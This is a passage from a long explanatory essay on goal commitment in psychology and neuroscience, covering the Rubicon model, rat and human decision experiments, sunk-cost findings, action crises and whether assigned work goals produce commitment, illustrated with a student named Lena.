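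The evidence mostly favours the first pattern. Across their 642 tests, Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when participants were highly motivated to pursue the goal. *Implementation Intentions*, an overview on the US National Cancer Institute's website, likewise states that plans work better when people hold the goal strongly and have it in mind. This evidence comes largely from comparing people or studies that also differ in other ways. For instance, motivated people may plan more carefully. An experiment that randomly varied both the strength of the goal and the presence of a plan would be more convincing.

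After the planning exercise in the failed go/no-go experiment, Sas and colleagues asked the students directly how strongly they intended to respond quickly to the number 5 and how confident they were that they could. The planners' answers did not differ significantly from the control group's, even though the planners had recited their plan ten times. But intending to press a key quickly in a seven-minute task is a very slight commitment, and the plan did not change the students' behaviour either, so the result is weak evidence about plans that do work.

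A strong commitment is also not enough to make a plan useful, as the parents in the vitamin D trial show. *Self-regulatory Problems*, another overview, explains that a plan may be unnecessary when there are few barriers, because people with a favourable intention will act anyway. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) found that people completed difficult goals about three times as often if they had made if-then plans for them. That finding is correlational, and people may plan more for the goals they care about most. The researchers therefore ran a second study in which everyone was assigned the same difficult goal and half made a plan, and the planners again did better. So plans seem to help most when a person wants to do something and has trouble doing it, which is much truer of the addicts in withdrawal than of students pressing a key.

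In a 1990 experiment by Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Ratajczak, planning brought undecided people closer to a decision. Planning may therefore help to create a commitment as well as serve one. Most studies of if-then plans could not have detected this, because their participants already had the goal.

The other finding is that a plan can affect people even when it doesn't help them reach their goal. The people who heard words from their own plan in one ear could not ignore them, although they had made the plan a day earlier and it had nothing to do with their current task. They presumably still held the goals behind their plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether the words would have distracted them as much if they had given up those goals.

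## Is becoming committed a sharp switch, and can it be reversed?

Most of the experiments so far compared people who had decided or planned with people who had not. They can show that the two groups differ, but not how a person moves from one state to the other. Lena may have changed on the evening she decided on Lisbon and stayed the same from then on, or she may have leaned towards Lisbon a little more with every form she filled in, with no sudden change that evening.

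On the first reading, commitment is a state a person enters at a particular moment. Information that arrives just after that moment should count for much less than information that arrives just before it, and further progress towards the goal should make little difference. On the second reading, commitment is a bias towards the current goal that grows as the person pursues it. Making the decision should have little effect by itself, and the person should become harder to sway as she gets closer to the goal.

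Whether a change is sharp and whether it can be reversed are separate questions. Flipping a light switch is a sharp change that can be reversed, while concrete hardens gradually and permanently.

Averages can make a sharp change look gradual. If one student abruptly stops considering alternatives after a week, another after two weeks and a third after three, the share still considering them falls from 100 per cent to 67, then 33, then 0. To detect a switch, a researcher has to know when each person changed.

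### When a rat makes up its mind

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, did this with rats. Each rat kept its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds while clicks came at random from loudspeakers on its left and right. It then turned to one side and got water if more clicks had come from that side. The clicks played for 0.2 to 1 second and averaged 40 per second in total, split 39 to 1 on the easiest trials and 26 to 14 on the hardest. Because the rat had to wait before turning, it could make up its mind well before it responded.

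The researchers recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. They had 12 rats, and each probe picked up about 318 neurons at a time. To make sense of so many neurons, they trained a neural network to summarise the activity as a single point, **z**, moving across a plane. The velocity of the point depends on where it is and on the clicks, **u**:

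velocity of **z** = F(**z**, **u**) + noise

F(**z**, 0) is how the point would move without clicks, and F(**z**, **u**) − F(**z**, 0) is the movement a click adds. Early in a trial, the point moved mainly in response to clicks, like a ball on nearly level ground that moves when tapped. Later it moved like a ball rolling down a slope, and the clicks hardly affected it. The second stretch of its path ran largely at right angles to the first. Luo and colleagues did not build these two regimes into the network, which received only the neural activity and the click times. A version restricted to earlier theories of decision-making fitted the data worse.

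They suspected that the rat made up its mind when the regime changed. To find that moment in individual trials, they used a simpler model in which each click on the right adds to a running total, each click on the left subtracts from it, and noise pushes it either way. The choice is final once the total reaches an upper or lower bound. If the upper bound were 5, a run of clicks that took the total from 3 to 5 would settle the choice, and ten later clicks on the left would not change it. In their version, each neuron also changes how it reflects the total when the bound is reached, so the researchers can estimate the time of that change from the recordings. They call this estimate the neurally inferred time of commitment.

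If the estimate is right, only clicks before this time should affect which way the rat turns. Luo and colleagues tested this on 9,397 trials in which the estimated time fell at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and at least 0.2 seconds before they ended. The influence of the clicks dropped abruptly to zero at the estimated time. When they lined up trials by the start of the clicks instead, they saw only a smooth curve, because the rats committed at different times in different trials.

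The time of commitment did not depend on when the clicks began or ended, and it could come a second or more before the rat moved. Commitment also differs from preparing to move. Rats often start to prepare a turn before they hear any clicks, because of what happened on earlier trials, but later clicks can still affect their choice. In these rats, at least, commitment came before the action, as it does in Gollwitzer's account.

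Luo and colleagues could find a time of commitment in only 34.7 per cent of trials, and the main test used 17 per cent. Trials where they found none were more common when the evidence was weak, and the rats were less accurate in them, as expected if the rats had often not decided by the time they had to answer. But the researchers may also have missed some commitments. The simpler model assumes an abrupt change, and they fitted it to the rats' choices as well as to the neurons, so the test isn't fully independent of that assumption. Still, a rat that was listening after the estimated time would have kept responding to the clicks, whatever the model assumed.

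The test also provides little evidence about whether a rat can change its mind, because the later clicks were ordinary and lasted 0.8 seconds at most. The rats had no reason to reconsider, such as a burst of clicks from the other side much louder than any before it. They also wanted water throughout, so they were committed to an answer rather than to a goal. Similarly, the women in the 1987 study chose only which pictures to use.

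### Octopus, crab or fish

Pursuing a goal usually takes many steps, and better options can turn up on the way. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this with a game in which players filled fishing nets. On each turn, players saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and added one of the three to their net. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched to another had to empty the net and start again. Players earned 25 pence for each full net and nothing for a partly filled one. The number of turns was fixed, so the aim was to fill nets quickly.

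The offers drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped. The table gives an invented example of a net that can hold 40 units and already contains 20 units of octopus. For simplicity, the offers in the example stay the same from then on.

| Offers | Turns to finish with octopus | Turns to finish with crab |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus 5, crab 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Octopus falls to 1, crab 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Octopus 5, crab jumps to 14 | 4 | 3 |

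In the first row the player should continue, and in the other two she should switch, even though she loses 20 units of octopus. Holton and colleagues call the fall in octopus "frustration" and the jump in crab "temptation".

In the real game the offers kept changing, so the best choice depended on how they would probably change next. The researchers approximated the best choice with a "tree-search" model, which simulates many possible futures and picks the kind of seafood that fills the net soonest on average. Thirty people played 300 turns in a brain scanner and another 100 outside it. The model predicted their choices better than three simpler rules did, such as taking the largest offer on the screen. But the players switched less readily than the model would have.

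Holton and colleagues measured this persistence bias as how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An unbiased player would score zero. Players as a group showed the bias, and it grew as the net filled up, although the evidence for the growth is only moderately strong (p = 0.022). The bias is the persistence that remains after the model accounts for the good reason players had to stay with a nearly full net.

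As the net filled, players responded less to both temptation (attractive alternatives) and frustration (a collapse in the current offer), but their response to temptation faded faster (d = 0.63). A player with a nearly full net of octopus might therefore overlook a glut of crab but still notice that the octopus had run out.

To find out why, Holton and colleagues added a second task to the turns outside the scanner. Pictures of the three animals appeared in random places for half a second, and players clicked where they remembered seeing each one. They located the animal they were collecting more quickly and accurately than the other two. Their accuracy for that animal improved the longer they had been collecting it, though they knew the task had no effect on the offers. Players who favoured their animal more in the memory task also had a stronger persistence bias in the scanner (correlation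 of 0.50). This resembles the narrowing of attention in the implemental mindset, except that here the narrowing increased during the pursuit.

In the scanner, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, rose with progress on the net, even between decisions. It rose more in people with a stronger persistence bias. The correlation was 0.46, but with 30 people the true value could plausibly be from 0.12 to 0.70.

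This correlation doesn't show that the region makes people persist, so Holton and colleagues also recruited 26 patients with brain damage and analysed the results of 23. Four had damage at the spot where activity in the scans had tracked progress most closely. They persisted less than the other patients and less than healthy people of the same age. In a separate search of the whole brain, which didn't use the scans, the researchers found that lower persistence was linked only to damage in the same region. This search identified the same four patients and one more.

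These five patients took 0.76 fewer turns to fill a net than the other patients. Their choices were no more random than anyone else's, so they seem to have switched at the right moments, not just more often. The "performance benefit" mentioned in the abstract is relative to the other patients. The five also took 0.32 fewer turns than the healthy group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Four or five people is a small sample, although it is reassuring that two kinds of evidence agree.

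Holton and colleagues argue from their findings that deliberation and implementation are not wholly discrete phases. If a person stopped evaluating alternatives once she had chosen, they say, she could not give up a goal when circumstances required it. They suggest that she pays selective attention to the goal. Attention comes in degrees, so she can strongly favour the goal and still notice an exceptional alternative.

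The argument works only against a phase that nobody can leave, a reading of the Rubicon that Gollwitzer gave up in 1990. A state can begin sharply and still allow an exit. The growth of the bias is a better objection, since a switch at the moment of choice would not explain why people become harder to sway later. But the average could rise gradually even if each player switched sharply, because some might have stopped looking at alternatives when the net was a quarter full and others when it was half full. Holton and colleagues did not identify a time at which individual players changed, whereas Luo and colleagues did this for individual trials.

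The game also showed players all three offers on every turn and made them pick one, while Lena can go for weeks without anyone asking her whether she would prefer the research job. If the main effect of a decision is that people stop asking themselves which option they prefer, a game that makes them choose every few seconds will miss most of that effect.

### Sunk costs in a waiting phase

In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported a before-and-after difference in sensitivity to sunk costs, which are costs already incurred that cannot be recovered, in three species. Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish described the task in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (2021) and repeated the human version online.

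In one task, a person has 30 minutes to watch four-second videos of landscapes, dancing, bicycle accidents or kittens. Each trial begins with an offer, such as a kitten video after a 20-second wait. In this offer phase, she can take as long as she likes to accept or skip. If she accepts, the countdown to the video starts and she enters the waiting phase, in which she can still quit at any time. Mice and rats did a similar task with flavoured food pellets.

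Suppose two people are waiting for a kitten video, and each has 10 seconds left. One has just accepted a 10-second wait, while the other accepted a 25-second wait and has already waited 15 seconds. The second person can't get those 15 seconds back, so they should not affect her choice to keep waiting. Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and people were all more likely to finish a wait the longer they had already spent on it. Time spent in the offer phase, before accepting, had no such effect. If sunk costs mattered simply because time had passed, we would expect the effect in both phases. Kazinka and colleagues suggest that accepting an offer may amount to crossing a "mental Rubicon".

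Their online study had two versions. The only difference was that the second had a button that changed colour every 7 to 10 seconds during the wait, and people had to click it within 2 seconds. The researchers added the button to make sure people were paying attention, but it distracted them from the wait. The table leaves out 33 people who accepted long waits but skipped short ones.

| | Original version | Version with the button |
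|---|---|---|
| Participants | 239 | 267 |
| Offers accepted | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| Quit after accepting | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Sunk-cost effect while waiting | Yes | None found |
| Sunk-cost effect during the offer | None found | None found |

The original version repeated the earlier pattern. With the button, people were choosier about offers but less likely to quit once they had accepted, and time already spent no longer made a difference. Kazinka and colleagues conclude that time already spent affects people only if they notice it.

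The Rubicon is harder to locate in this task. In the original version, people became much less likely to quit after about five seconds of waiting, and Kazinka and colleagues suggest that this was when people moved from deliberation to implementation. But they also treat accepting the offer, which happened before the wait began, as the commitment. They also suggest that the button may have put people in a more implemental mindset, which would explain why fewer quit. If so, an implemental mindset goes with a sunk-cost effect in one version but not in the other.

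Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) argue in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* that there may be no sunk-cost effect to explain. They attribute the pattern to attrition bias, which arises when the people who drop out differ from those who remain. Suppose 200 people accept a 10-second wait. Half are keen on the video and never quit. The other half are lukewarm and have a 50 per cent chance of quitting in any 10 seconds. At the end, 100 keen and 50 lukewarm people remain, so 75 per cent of those who had 10 seconds to go have finished.

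Now suppose that 200 such people accept a 20-second wait. After 10 seconds, 100 keen and 50 lukewarm people remain, or 75 per cent of the group. After 20 seconds, 100 keen and 25 lukewarm people remain, or 83 per cent of the 150 who were still waiting at 10 seconds. People who had already waited were more likely to stay, but only because some of the lukewarm people had left, since nobody took the time they had spent into account. The same thing can happen within one person who is keen on some trials and lukewarm on others.

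This is a serious problem for the online study. Kazinka and colleagues pooled all participants' choices, so patient people were probably overrepresented among those who had waited a long time. The effect disappeared in the button version, but that does not rule out this explanation, because fewer people quit in that version and there was less attrition to produce a false effect.

Redish, Sweis and colleagues replied later in 2022 that the sunk-cost effect depends on what subjects can tell about both the time they have spent and the time they have left. Attrition does not obviously explain this, because an impatient person should drop out whether or not she knows how long she has waited. A mouse experiment by Sweis and colleagues, described by Kazinka and colleagues, also supports the reply. After the researchers altered the strength of a connection between the prefrontal cortex and the striatum,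 the mice quit less often but showed a larger sunk-cost effect. On the simplest version of the attrition argument, less quitting should have made the effect smaller.

Altering the connection did not change which offers the mice accepted. This is evidence that accepting an offer and sticking with it depend on partly different processes, even if the sunk-cost effect is a statistical artifact. Attrition probably explains part of the effect, and the rest is probably real. Other findings on sunk costs have proved fragile. Bogdanov et al. (2026) mention a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce an apparent sunk-cost effect for mental effort.

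### When doubts come back

These tasks lasted a few hours at most and gave people little reason to question a goal they cared about. Veronika Brandstätter had shown with Frank that planners quit sooner once they see that a task is hopeless. She later studied people who are unsure whether their goal is hopeless, a state she calls an action crisis. They have already invested a good deal in the goal and are torn between continuing and giving up, usually after repeated setbacks or because the goal has lost its appeal.

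If setbacks can reopen a decision, people in an action crisis should think like people who have not yet decided. Brandstätter and Schüler (2013), in *Action crisis and cost–benefit thinking*, tested this in two laboratory experiments and two field studies of relationships, sport and university courses. People in a crisis thought about the costs and benefits of their goal more often and more intensively than people not in one. In a surprise memory test, they recognised more items about costs and benefits and fewer about carrying out a goal.

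This is nearly the opposite of the collage experiment, in which men who had just chosen remembered more about how to proceed. It also helps to explain why men listed hardly any disadvantages when Taylor and Gollwitzer asked them to question a decision. Being asked to think again did little to make them reconsider, whereas repeated setbacks seem to have that effect. The field studies were correlational, though, so people may be in a crisis because they think so much about disadvantages.

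To see which comes first, Brandstätter and her colleagues followed students over a semester. Each student named two goals for her studies and two for her leisure time. At the beginning and end of the semester, she used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate six statements about each goal, such as "I have thought of disengaging from my goal". She also rated how attainable the goals were and, in the second study, how desirable.

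Each figure in the table is the number of standard deviations by which a score at the end of the semester differs when the other measure was one standard deviation higher at the beginning. The calculation holds constant the starting level of the measure being predicted.

| Earlier score and later score | 58 students | 283 students |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis, then attainability | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Crisis, then desirability | Not measured | −0.20 |
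| Attainability, then crisis | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Desirability, then crisis | Not measured | 0.01 |

Students who had more doubts at the start later rated their goals as less attainable and less desirable, but low ratings at the start did not predict more doubts later. Brandstätter and her colleagues infer that a crisis wears away the favourable view of the goal that normally keeps people going, which prepares them to give the goal up.

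The effects are small. In the larger study, a student whose crisis score was one standard deviation higher in the autumn rated her goals about 0.1 points less desirable at the end of the semester, on a five-point scale. In the smaller study, the result for attainability fell just short of statistical significance, and answers to the three attainability questions were only weakly consistent with one another. A third factor, such as a failed test, could also produce the pattern, since a student who fails in October may start to doubt at once but take until January to admit that her chances are poor.

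The direction of influence is less clear than these figures suggest. Ghassemi, Bernecker and colleagues (2017), in *The process of disengagement from personal goals*, reported "reciprocal influences" between action crises and judgements of how desirable and attainable a goal is. Influence in both directions seems more plausible, because a goal that looks worse is an obvious reason for doubt. It would also mean that doubts can make a goal look worse, which can then increase the doubts.

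Brandstätter and her colleagues also asked male runners about their doubts two weeks before a marathon, and analysed saliva samples from 51 of them. Runners with more doubts had a steeper rise in the stress hormone cortisol during the race and finished later. The correlation between doubts and finishing time was 0.35, so runners who scored one standard deviation higher on doubts tended to finish about 10 minutes later. The average time was 3 hours 44 minutes. Runners with more doubts had also trained somewhat less, but judging by the published correlations, this accounts for only about a quarter of the link between doubts and finishing time.

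Gollwitzer has taken up the idea of an action crisis. In *processes of disengagement*, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2022) describe it as being torn between staying engaged with a goal and disengaging from it, and they discuss evidence that people in an action crisis may feel worse after well-meant support. The concept fills a gap in the original model, which explained how people reach a decision but offered little on how they reconsider it before the action is over. Philosophers have written more about when people ought to reconsider.

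Brandstätter follows Eric Klinger in seeing giving up as a process. Klinger observed that people try harder when they meet an obstacle, and in the 1970s he proposed that this is the first stage of a cycle. If trying harder fails, he thought, people become angry, then resigned, and finally free to take up something else. As of 2013, nobody had tested the full cycle.

The questionnaire results are consistent with a gradual process but can't prove it. The average crisis score was about 2.3 out of 5, so many students had mild doubts and few were in a serious crisis. But because the two measurements were months apart, a student who suddenly started to reconsider her goal one evening, after a bad mark, would have the same scores as one whose doubts grew slowly.

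People can also be drawn to alternatives without doubting their goal. In *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying*, Stojanovic, Grund and Fries (2020) cite a study in which students reported wanting to do something else 63.1 per cent of the time while studying. They object that the Rubicon model separates the phases too strictly, since there is "a bridge leading back" to the options a person has turned down. Gorges and Grund (2017) point out in *Aiming at a Moving Target* that competing goals can still distract people and make them doubt after they have decided.

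This is evidence against the idea that a decision stops people from thinking about alternatives. But a student who wishes she were at the cinema is not necessarily reconsidering whether to get a degree, or even whether to study that evening. Wanting to do something else is common, and probably much more common than seriously considering giving up the goal.

### From one second to several months

Luo and colleagues confine their conclusions to decisions that take from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Lena will pursue her goal for at least six months, during which she will sleep, work on other things and forget about Lisbon for days at a time. A pattern of neural activity like the one in the rats could not last that long. Her commitment has to be stored in memory and become active again when something reminds her of it. The rat study therefore shows that a brain can settle a decision abruptly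 and then ignore further evidence, but not that Lena's brain did so when she decided.

Brief choices and long-term goals may nevertheless be connected. Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, propose that the striatum keeps an animal engaged with actions, strategies and goals in much the same way, but over different lengths of time. On their account, the prefrontal cortex can change what the animal is engaged with, either by switching it to another option within milliseconds or seconds, or by altering, over minutes or hours, what the striatum has learned.

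In one reported case, a patient remarked that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, about a minute after doctors began to stimulate his ventral striatum. He went the day after the operation. The case suggests that a person can adopt a goal quickly even if they can't act on it until later. But he was already in Cologne and might have thought of the cathedral without the stimulation. The proposal is a framework for further research, and most of the evidence for it comes from rodents and short tasks.

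The closest evidence for a switch in people is still the drop in deliberative thoughts in the 1987 experiment. It shows a large change within minutes, though not an instant one, and the choice was again small. For goals that people pursue for months, the evidence is mainly gradual changes in questionnaire scores.

These findings would fit together if a decision closed the question and set a threshold for reopening it. Before Lena decides, she compares Lisbon with the research job, and any difference between them matters. Afterwards she stops comparing them and starts again only if something pushes her over the threshold. The question can close suddenly, while the threshold rises gradually as she makes progress.

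Lena's wish to go to Lisbon had a strength of 8, and her wish to take the research job 6.3. Suppose that in the first week she would reconsider if the job led Lisbon by more than 2 points, but that halfway through the application it would have to lead by more than 4. If a professor then improves the job and its strength rises to 11, it leads by 3 points, so Lena would reconsider in the first week but not halfway through. If instead the enrolment office rejects her papers and her funding falls through, Lisbon might drop to 2. The original job would then lead by 4.3 points, and she would reconsider even halfway through. To match the fishing game more closely, the example would also have to give a rise in the job's value less weight than an equal fall in Lisbon's, with the difference growing as she nears the goal.

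In these terms, the ordinary clicks that the rats ignored were too weak to reach the threshold. People with a nearly full net had a higher threshold than people who had just started. In the video task, people stopped deliberating once they accepted an offer. Any true sunk-cost effect there would mean that the threshold rises with the time spent. An action crisis begins when setbacks exceed the threshold and the person starts to weigh costs and benefits again.

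This account is easy to fit to known results because the threshold can be set wherever it is needed. The gradual part has better support in people than the sharp part. A bias that grows from the first moment of interest could explain the fishing game and the action crises without any switch. To tell the two apart, researchers could follow students like Lena from before their decision until they leave, and show them an alternative of known value every few days. If there is a switch, each student's willingness to consider the alternative should drop suddenly around her own decision, and the drop should still appear when the researchers align the students' data by decision date.

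## Can a goal set by someone else become a commitment?

In the Rubicon model, a person becomes committed when she stops deliberating and chooses a goal, as Lena does when she settles on Lisbon. But people often act on a request or an order, and AI systems also work on tasks they are given. If an assigned goal (one set by someone other than the person who pursues it) cannot commit her, the model leaves out much of working life. If it can commit her as firmly as a goal she chose, then commitment does not require the deliberation that the model puts before it.

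Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's case for separating choosing from striving relied on Locke's experiments, in which the experimenter assigned the goals. They also concluded, from little evidence, that it makes no difference who sets a goal. Work psychologists have much more evidence about assigned goals. According to *Antecedents of Educational Goal Commitment* (2012), researchers have mainly used assigned goals to study the sources of goal commitment, and still need to find out how people become committed to personal ones. This research therefore provides the least evidence about personal goals, which are the standard case in the Rubicon model.

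### Does it help to take part?

Suppose Lena takes a summer job scanning old files in a city archive to save money for Lisbon. Her supervisor can assign her a goal of 60 files a day, agree on a number with her (a participative goal) or let her pick one (a self-set goal). One would expect her to care most about a number she picked and least about one her supervisor assigned.

By the 1980s, the organisational psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions on this question. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, reports that Latham thought taking part in setting a goal makes little difference to commitment or performance, while Erez thought people perform better if they have come to accept the goal through group discussion. Earlier studies supported both positions.

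The effect of taking part is hard to isolate because people who help set their goals may end up with different ones. In 1975 Latham and Gary Yukl found that loggers with little schooling produced more when they had helped set their goals, but those goals were also higher than the ones assigned to other loggers. If Lena and her supervisor agree on 70 files, and she scans more than a colleague who was assigned 60, the higher target may be the reason, rather than the conversation. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning one person the goal that another helped set. In 1982 Latham and Marshall compared all three kinds of goal among government employees and found no significant differences in performance.

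To explain Erez's results, she and Latham reviewed each other's studies for differences and then designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Latham, Erez and Locke published the series in 1988. The most important difference was how the experimenter assigned the goal. In Erez's studies the experimenter told people what to do without explanation, while in Latham's the experimenter gave a reason and was friendly about it. The three called these styles "tell" and "tell and sell". In the new experiments, people who heard a reason did about as well as people who had helped to set the goal, while people who received a curt order did worse than both.

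Latham and Erez were both right about their own experiments, because they had compared participation with different kinds of order. The result poses a problem for the Rubicon model, since the people who heard a reason had not chosen the goal from among others. But they could still weigh the reason. If the supervisor asks for 60 files a day because the building closes in August, Lena can judge whether the target makes sense and come to agree with it. Perhaps commitment requires only the chance to endorse a goal, rather than the freedom to choose it. The experiments do not quite establish this, because "tell and sell" combined a reason with a friendlier manner.

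Taking part can also help people work out how to reach a goal. In a 1994 experiment, Latham, Winters and Locke gave people equally hard goals on a complex task. Helping to set the goal made no difference to performance, but people who discussed how to do the task performed better because they found better strategies and felt more capable.

### How much does commitment add to a goal?

Goal-setting researchers have long assumed that a hard goal improves performance only if people are committed to it. Lena will not scan any faster because of a target she ignores. In statistical terms, commitment should change how strongly difficulty affects performance:

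performance = a + b × difficulty + c × commitment + d × (difficulty × commitment)

The theory predicts that *d* is positive. Almost everyone in the field believed this, but few studies had tested it. *The moderating role of goal commitment on the goal difficulty performance relationship* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1998) combined those studies. The last term explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in performance.

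Even an effect that small can matter. Suppose that every measure has a standard deviation of 1, that difficulty and commitment are unrelated, and that one step up in difficulty raises performance by 0.30 in people of average commitment. A term that explains 3 per cent of the variation has a *d* of about 0.17, the square root of 0.03. The same step then raises performance by 0.47 in someone whose commitment is one standard deviation above average and by 0.13 in someone one standard deviation below. If the term explains 1 per cent, the figures are 0.40 and 0.20. Volunteers in an experiment also tend to accept whatever goal they are given, and if nearly everyone is committed, differences in commitment cannot explain much.

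A year later, Klein, Wesson and colleagues (1999) combined 83 samples in *Goal commitment and the goal-setting process*. According to *Goal Commitment*, a short summary for managers, they found commitment critical to high performance, especially when goals are difficult. This conflicts less with the 3 per cent than it seems to, because "especially when goals are difficult" describes the same interaction without giving its size. The summary also mentions a study of rehabilitation counsellors by Renn (2003), in which those who received more feedback performed better if they were highly committed to their goals, and worse if they were not.

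Donovan and Radosevich's result also depended on how researchers had measured commitment. On self-report scales, people rate how committed they are. Discrepancy measures compare the assigned goal with the goal a person says she is aiming for. If the supervisor wants 60 files and Lena is privately aiming for 50, the gap is 10, and a larger gap counts as weaker commitment. Tubbs and Dahl had recommended discrepancy measures in 1991. Wright, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994), in *On the Meaning and Measurement of Goal Commitment*, raised theoretical, practical and empirical problems with them. One obvious problem is that Lena may be thoroughly committed to scanning 50 files. But the gap does show that she has replaced her supervisor's goal with one of her own, which a self-report can miss.

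Epton, Currie and Armitage combined 384 effects from randomised trials with 16,523 participants and found that goals worked especially well when they were difficult, set publicly or shared by a group. People may feel more committed to a goal they have announced, which could explain the advantage of public goals. But trials with public goals may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that commitment is the reason.

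### Four bonds to the same files

People with the same low commitment score may be tied to a task for different reasons. *Reconceptualizing workplace commitment to redress a stretched construct* (Klein, Molloy and Brinsfield, 2012) arranges psychological bonds on a continuum. In acquiescence, a person sees no alternative and resigns herself to the bond. In an instrumental bond, she stays because she would lose too much by leaving. In commitment, she accepts the bond willingly, is dedicated to its target and takes responsibility for it. In identification, she defines herself partly through the target. Lena could have any of these bonds to her scanning.

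| Bond | Why Lena scans 60 files a day | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Her supervisor said so, and she sees no way round it | An easy way out |
| Instrumental | She needs the wages for Lisbon | A better-paid job |
| Commitment | She has made it her business to save the files before the building closes | Learning that nobody can use the scans |
| Identification | She thinks of herself as an archivist | No longer seeing herself that way |

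She scans 60 files in every row, so a supervisor who looks only at output could not tell the bonds apart.

Klein and his co-authors use "commitment" more narrowly than the Rubicon model, which requires only a decision that closes the question. If Lena had coolly worked out that the wages were worth the boredom, she would be committed in the model's sense, although Klein would call her bond instrumental. Acquiescence is a harder case for the model. If Lena had merely acquiesced, she would not be deliberating, but only because she had never considered the question. An observer who met her halfway through the summer might wrongly infer that she had made a decision.

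In 2014, Klein and three colleagues published a four-item questionnaire to measure commitment. People rate from 1 to 5 how committed they are to something, how much they care about it, how dedicated they are to it, and how far they have chosen to be committed to it. The last item suits assigned goals well, because Lena can choose to commit herself to a target that she did not choose. But the average score doesn't show how she answered that item. If she gives 4, 4, 4 and 1, she scores 3.25, the same as a colleague who gives 3, 3, 3 and 4, even though she cares more about the files and feels much less that she chose to be committed to them.

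For the other bonds, researchers mostly use scales about people's ties to their employers. The scale for continuance commitment, the need to stay in an organisation, comes closest to measuring instrumental bonds. In 1987 McGee and Ford found that an early version mixed having a lot to lose by leaving with lacking alternatives, which is closer to acquiescence. Identification scales include items such as whether criticism of the organisation feels like a personal insult.

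These scales overlap a good deal. *Further Evidence for the Validity of the KUT* (Colledani, Falvo and colleagues, 2024) cites correlations between the four-item questionnaire and two older scales, 0.69 with affective commitment (wanting to stay) and 0.58 with normative commitment (feeling that one ought to). Squaring these gives the shared variation, 48 and 34 per cent. *Are "Different" Employee–Organizational Bonds All That Different?* (Oliveira, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compares bonds across more than 1,400 studies and finds affective commitment and identification so similar in their causes and effects that the two measures look largely redundant. Continuance and normative commitment were more distinct.

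*Employees' Organizational Identification and Affective Organizational Commitment* gives more support to the distinction between identification and affective commitment. A statistical model that kept the two separate fitted employees' answers significantly better than one that merged them, but the difference was small. Merging them lowered the score on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, from 0.97 to 0.96.

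For assigned goals, the most important distinction is between staying because one has to and staying because one wants to, and the questionnaires measure that one better. It is less certain that they would do so for a task like a summer's scanning, since most of this research concerns commitment to employers. In one exception, Klein, Brinsfield and Cooper (2021) asked 712 employees why they were committed to an organisation, a co-worker, an occupation or an organisational goal, and sorted the answers into 15 explanations. People's own reasons are therefore more varied than a four-part scheme might suggest.

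### Is complying a decision?

A defender of the Rubicon model can reply that people pursue an assigned goal only after deciding to comply. Lena can scan 60 files, refuse, or scan 40 and hope nobody checks. She can weigh these options as she weighed Lisbon, considering consequences such as her wages and her supervisor's annoyance. On this view she still crosses a Rubicon, but she is choosing whether to comply.

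Someone who decides to comply with another person's goal has not necessarily become committed to it. Mikulincer, Zur and Shaver, in *An Attachment Perspective on Trust and Compliance*, contrast compliance that comes from a person's values with compliance that comes from fear, and either could lead to a decision to comply. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 people continued to the maximum voltage. When he gave his orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 did, and some of the others assured him that they were raising the voltage while they gave the weakest shock. Many of the people who obeyed him in person were therefore probably responding to his presence rather than committed to his goal.

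Other people comply without seeming to decide. In 1978, Ellen Langer and her colleagues Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go first at a university copying machine. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Request | 5 pages | 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Everyone at a copying machine has to make copies, so the first reason is empty, yet for a small favour it worked as well as the real one. Langer concluded that people had responded to the form of the request without thinking about its content. They seem to have started weighing the content once the favour was big enough to inconvenience them. The study also suggests that "tell and sell" may work partly because people hear something that sounds like a reason.

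Langer's result counts against the claim that complying always involves a decision. But it doesn't show that people can become committed without deciding, because letting someone copy five pages takes only a minute. John Bargh, Gollwitzer and three colleagues came closer in 2001 by trying to give people a goal without their knowledge. Fifty-seven per cent of people who had just read words about achievement kept working on a word puzzle after being told to stop, compared with 22 per cent of a control group. If this is right, people can at least persist with a goal they never decided to adopt. But the evidence is shaky, because in 2013 Harris and colleagues twice failed to reproduce a related finding from the same paper, that such words improve performance.

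The defender can also place the decision earlier. Lena agreed to follow reasonable instructions when she took the job, and volunteers do much the same when they sign up for an experiment. Gollwitzer makes a similar allowance for opportunities within a career a person has already chosen. This is a sensible description of work, but it defends the model too easily, because almost anyone who obeys an order has agreed to something at some point.

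It also makes Lena committed to her job and only indirectly to the files. Her supervisor could find out whether she was committed to the files themselves by cancelling the goal. Suppose he told her on Wednesday that nobody needed the scans any more. If she had only been doing as he asked, she would put down the next file without regret. If she had become committed to saving the files, she would object, or at least mind.

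### Signs of commitment without a free choice

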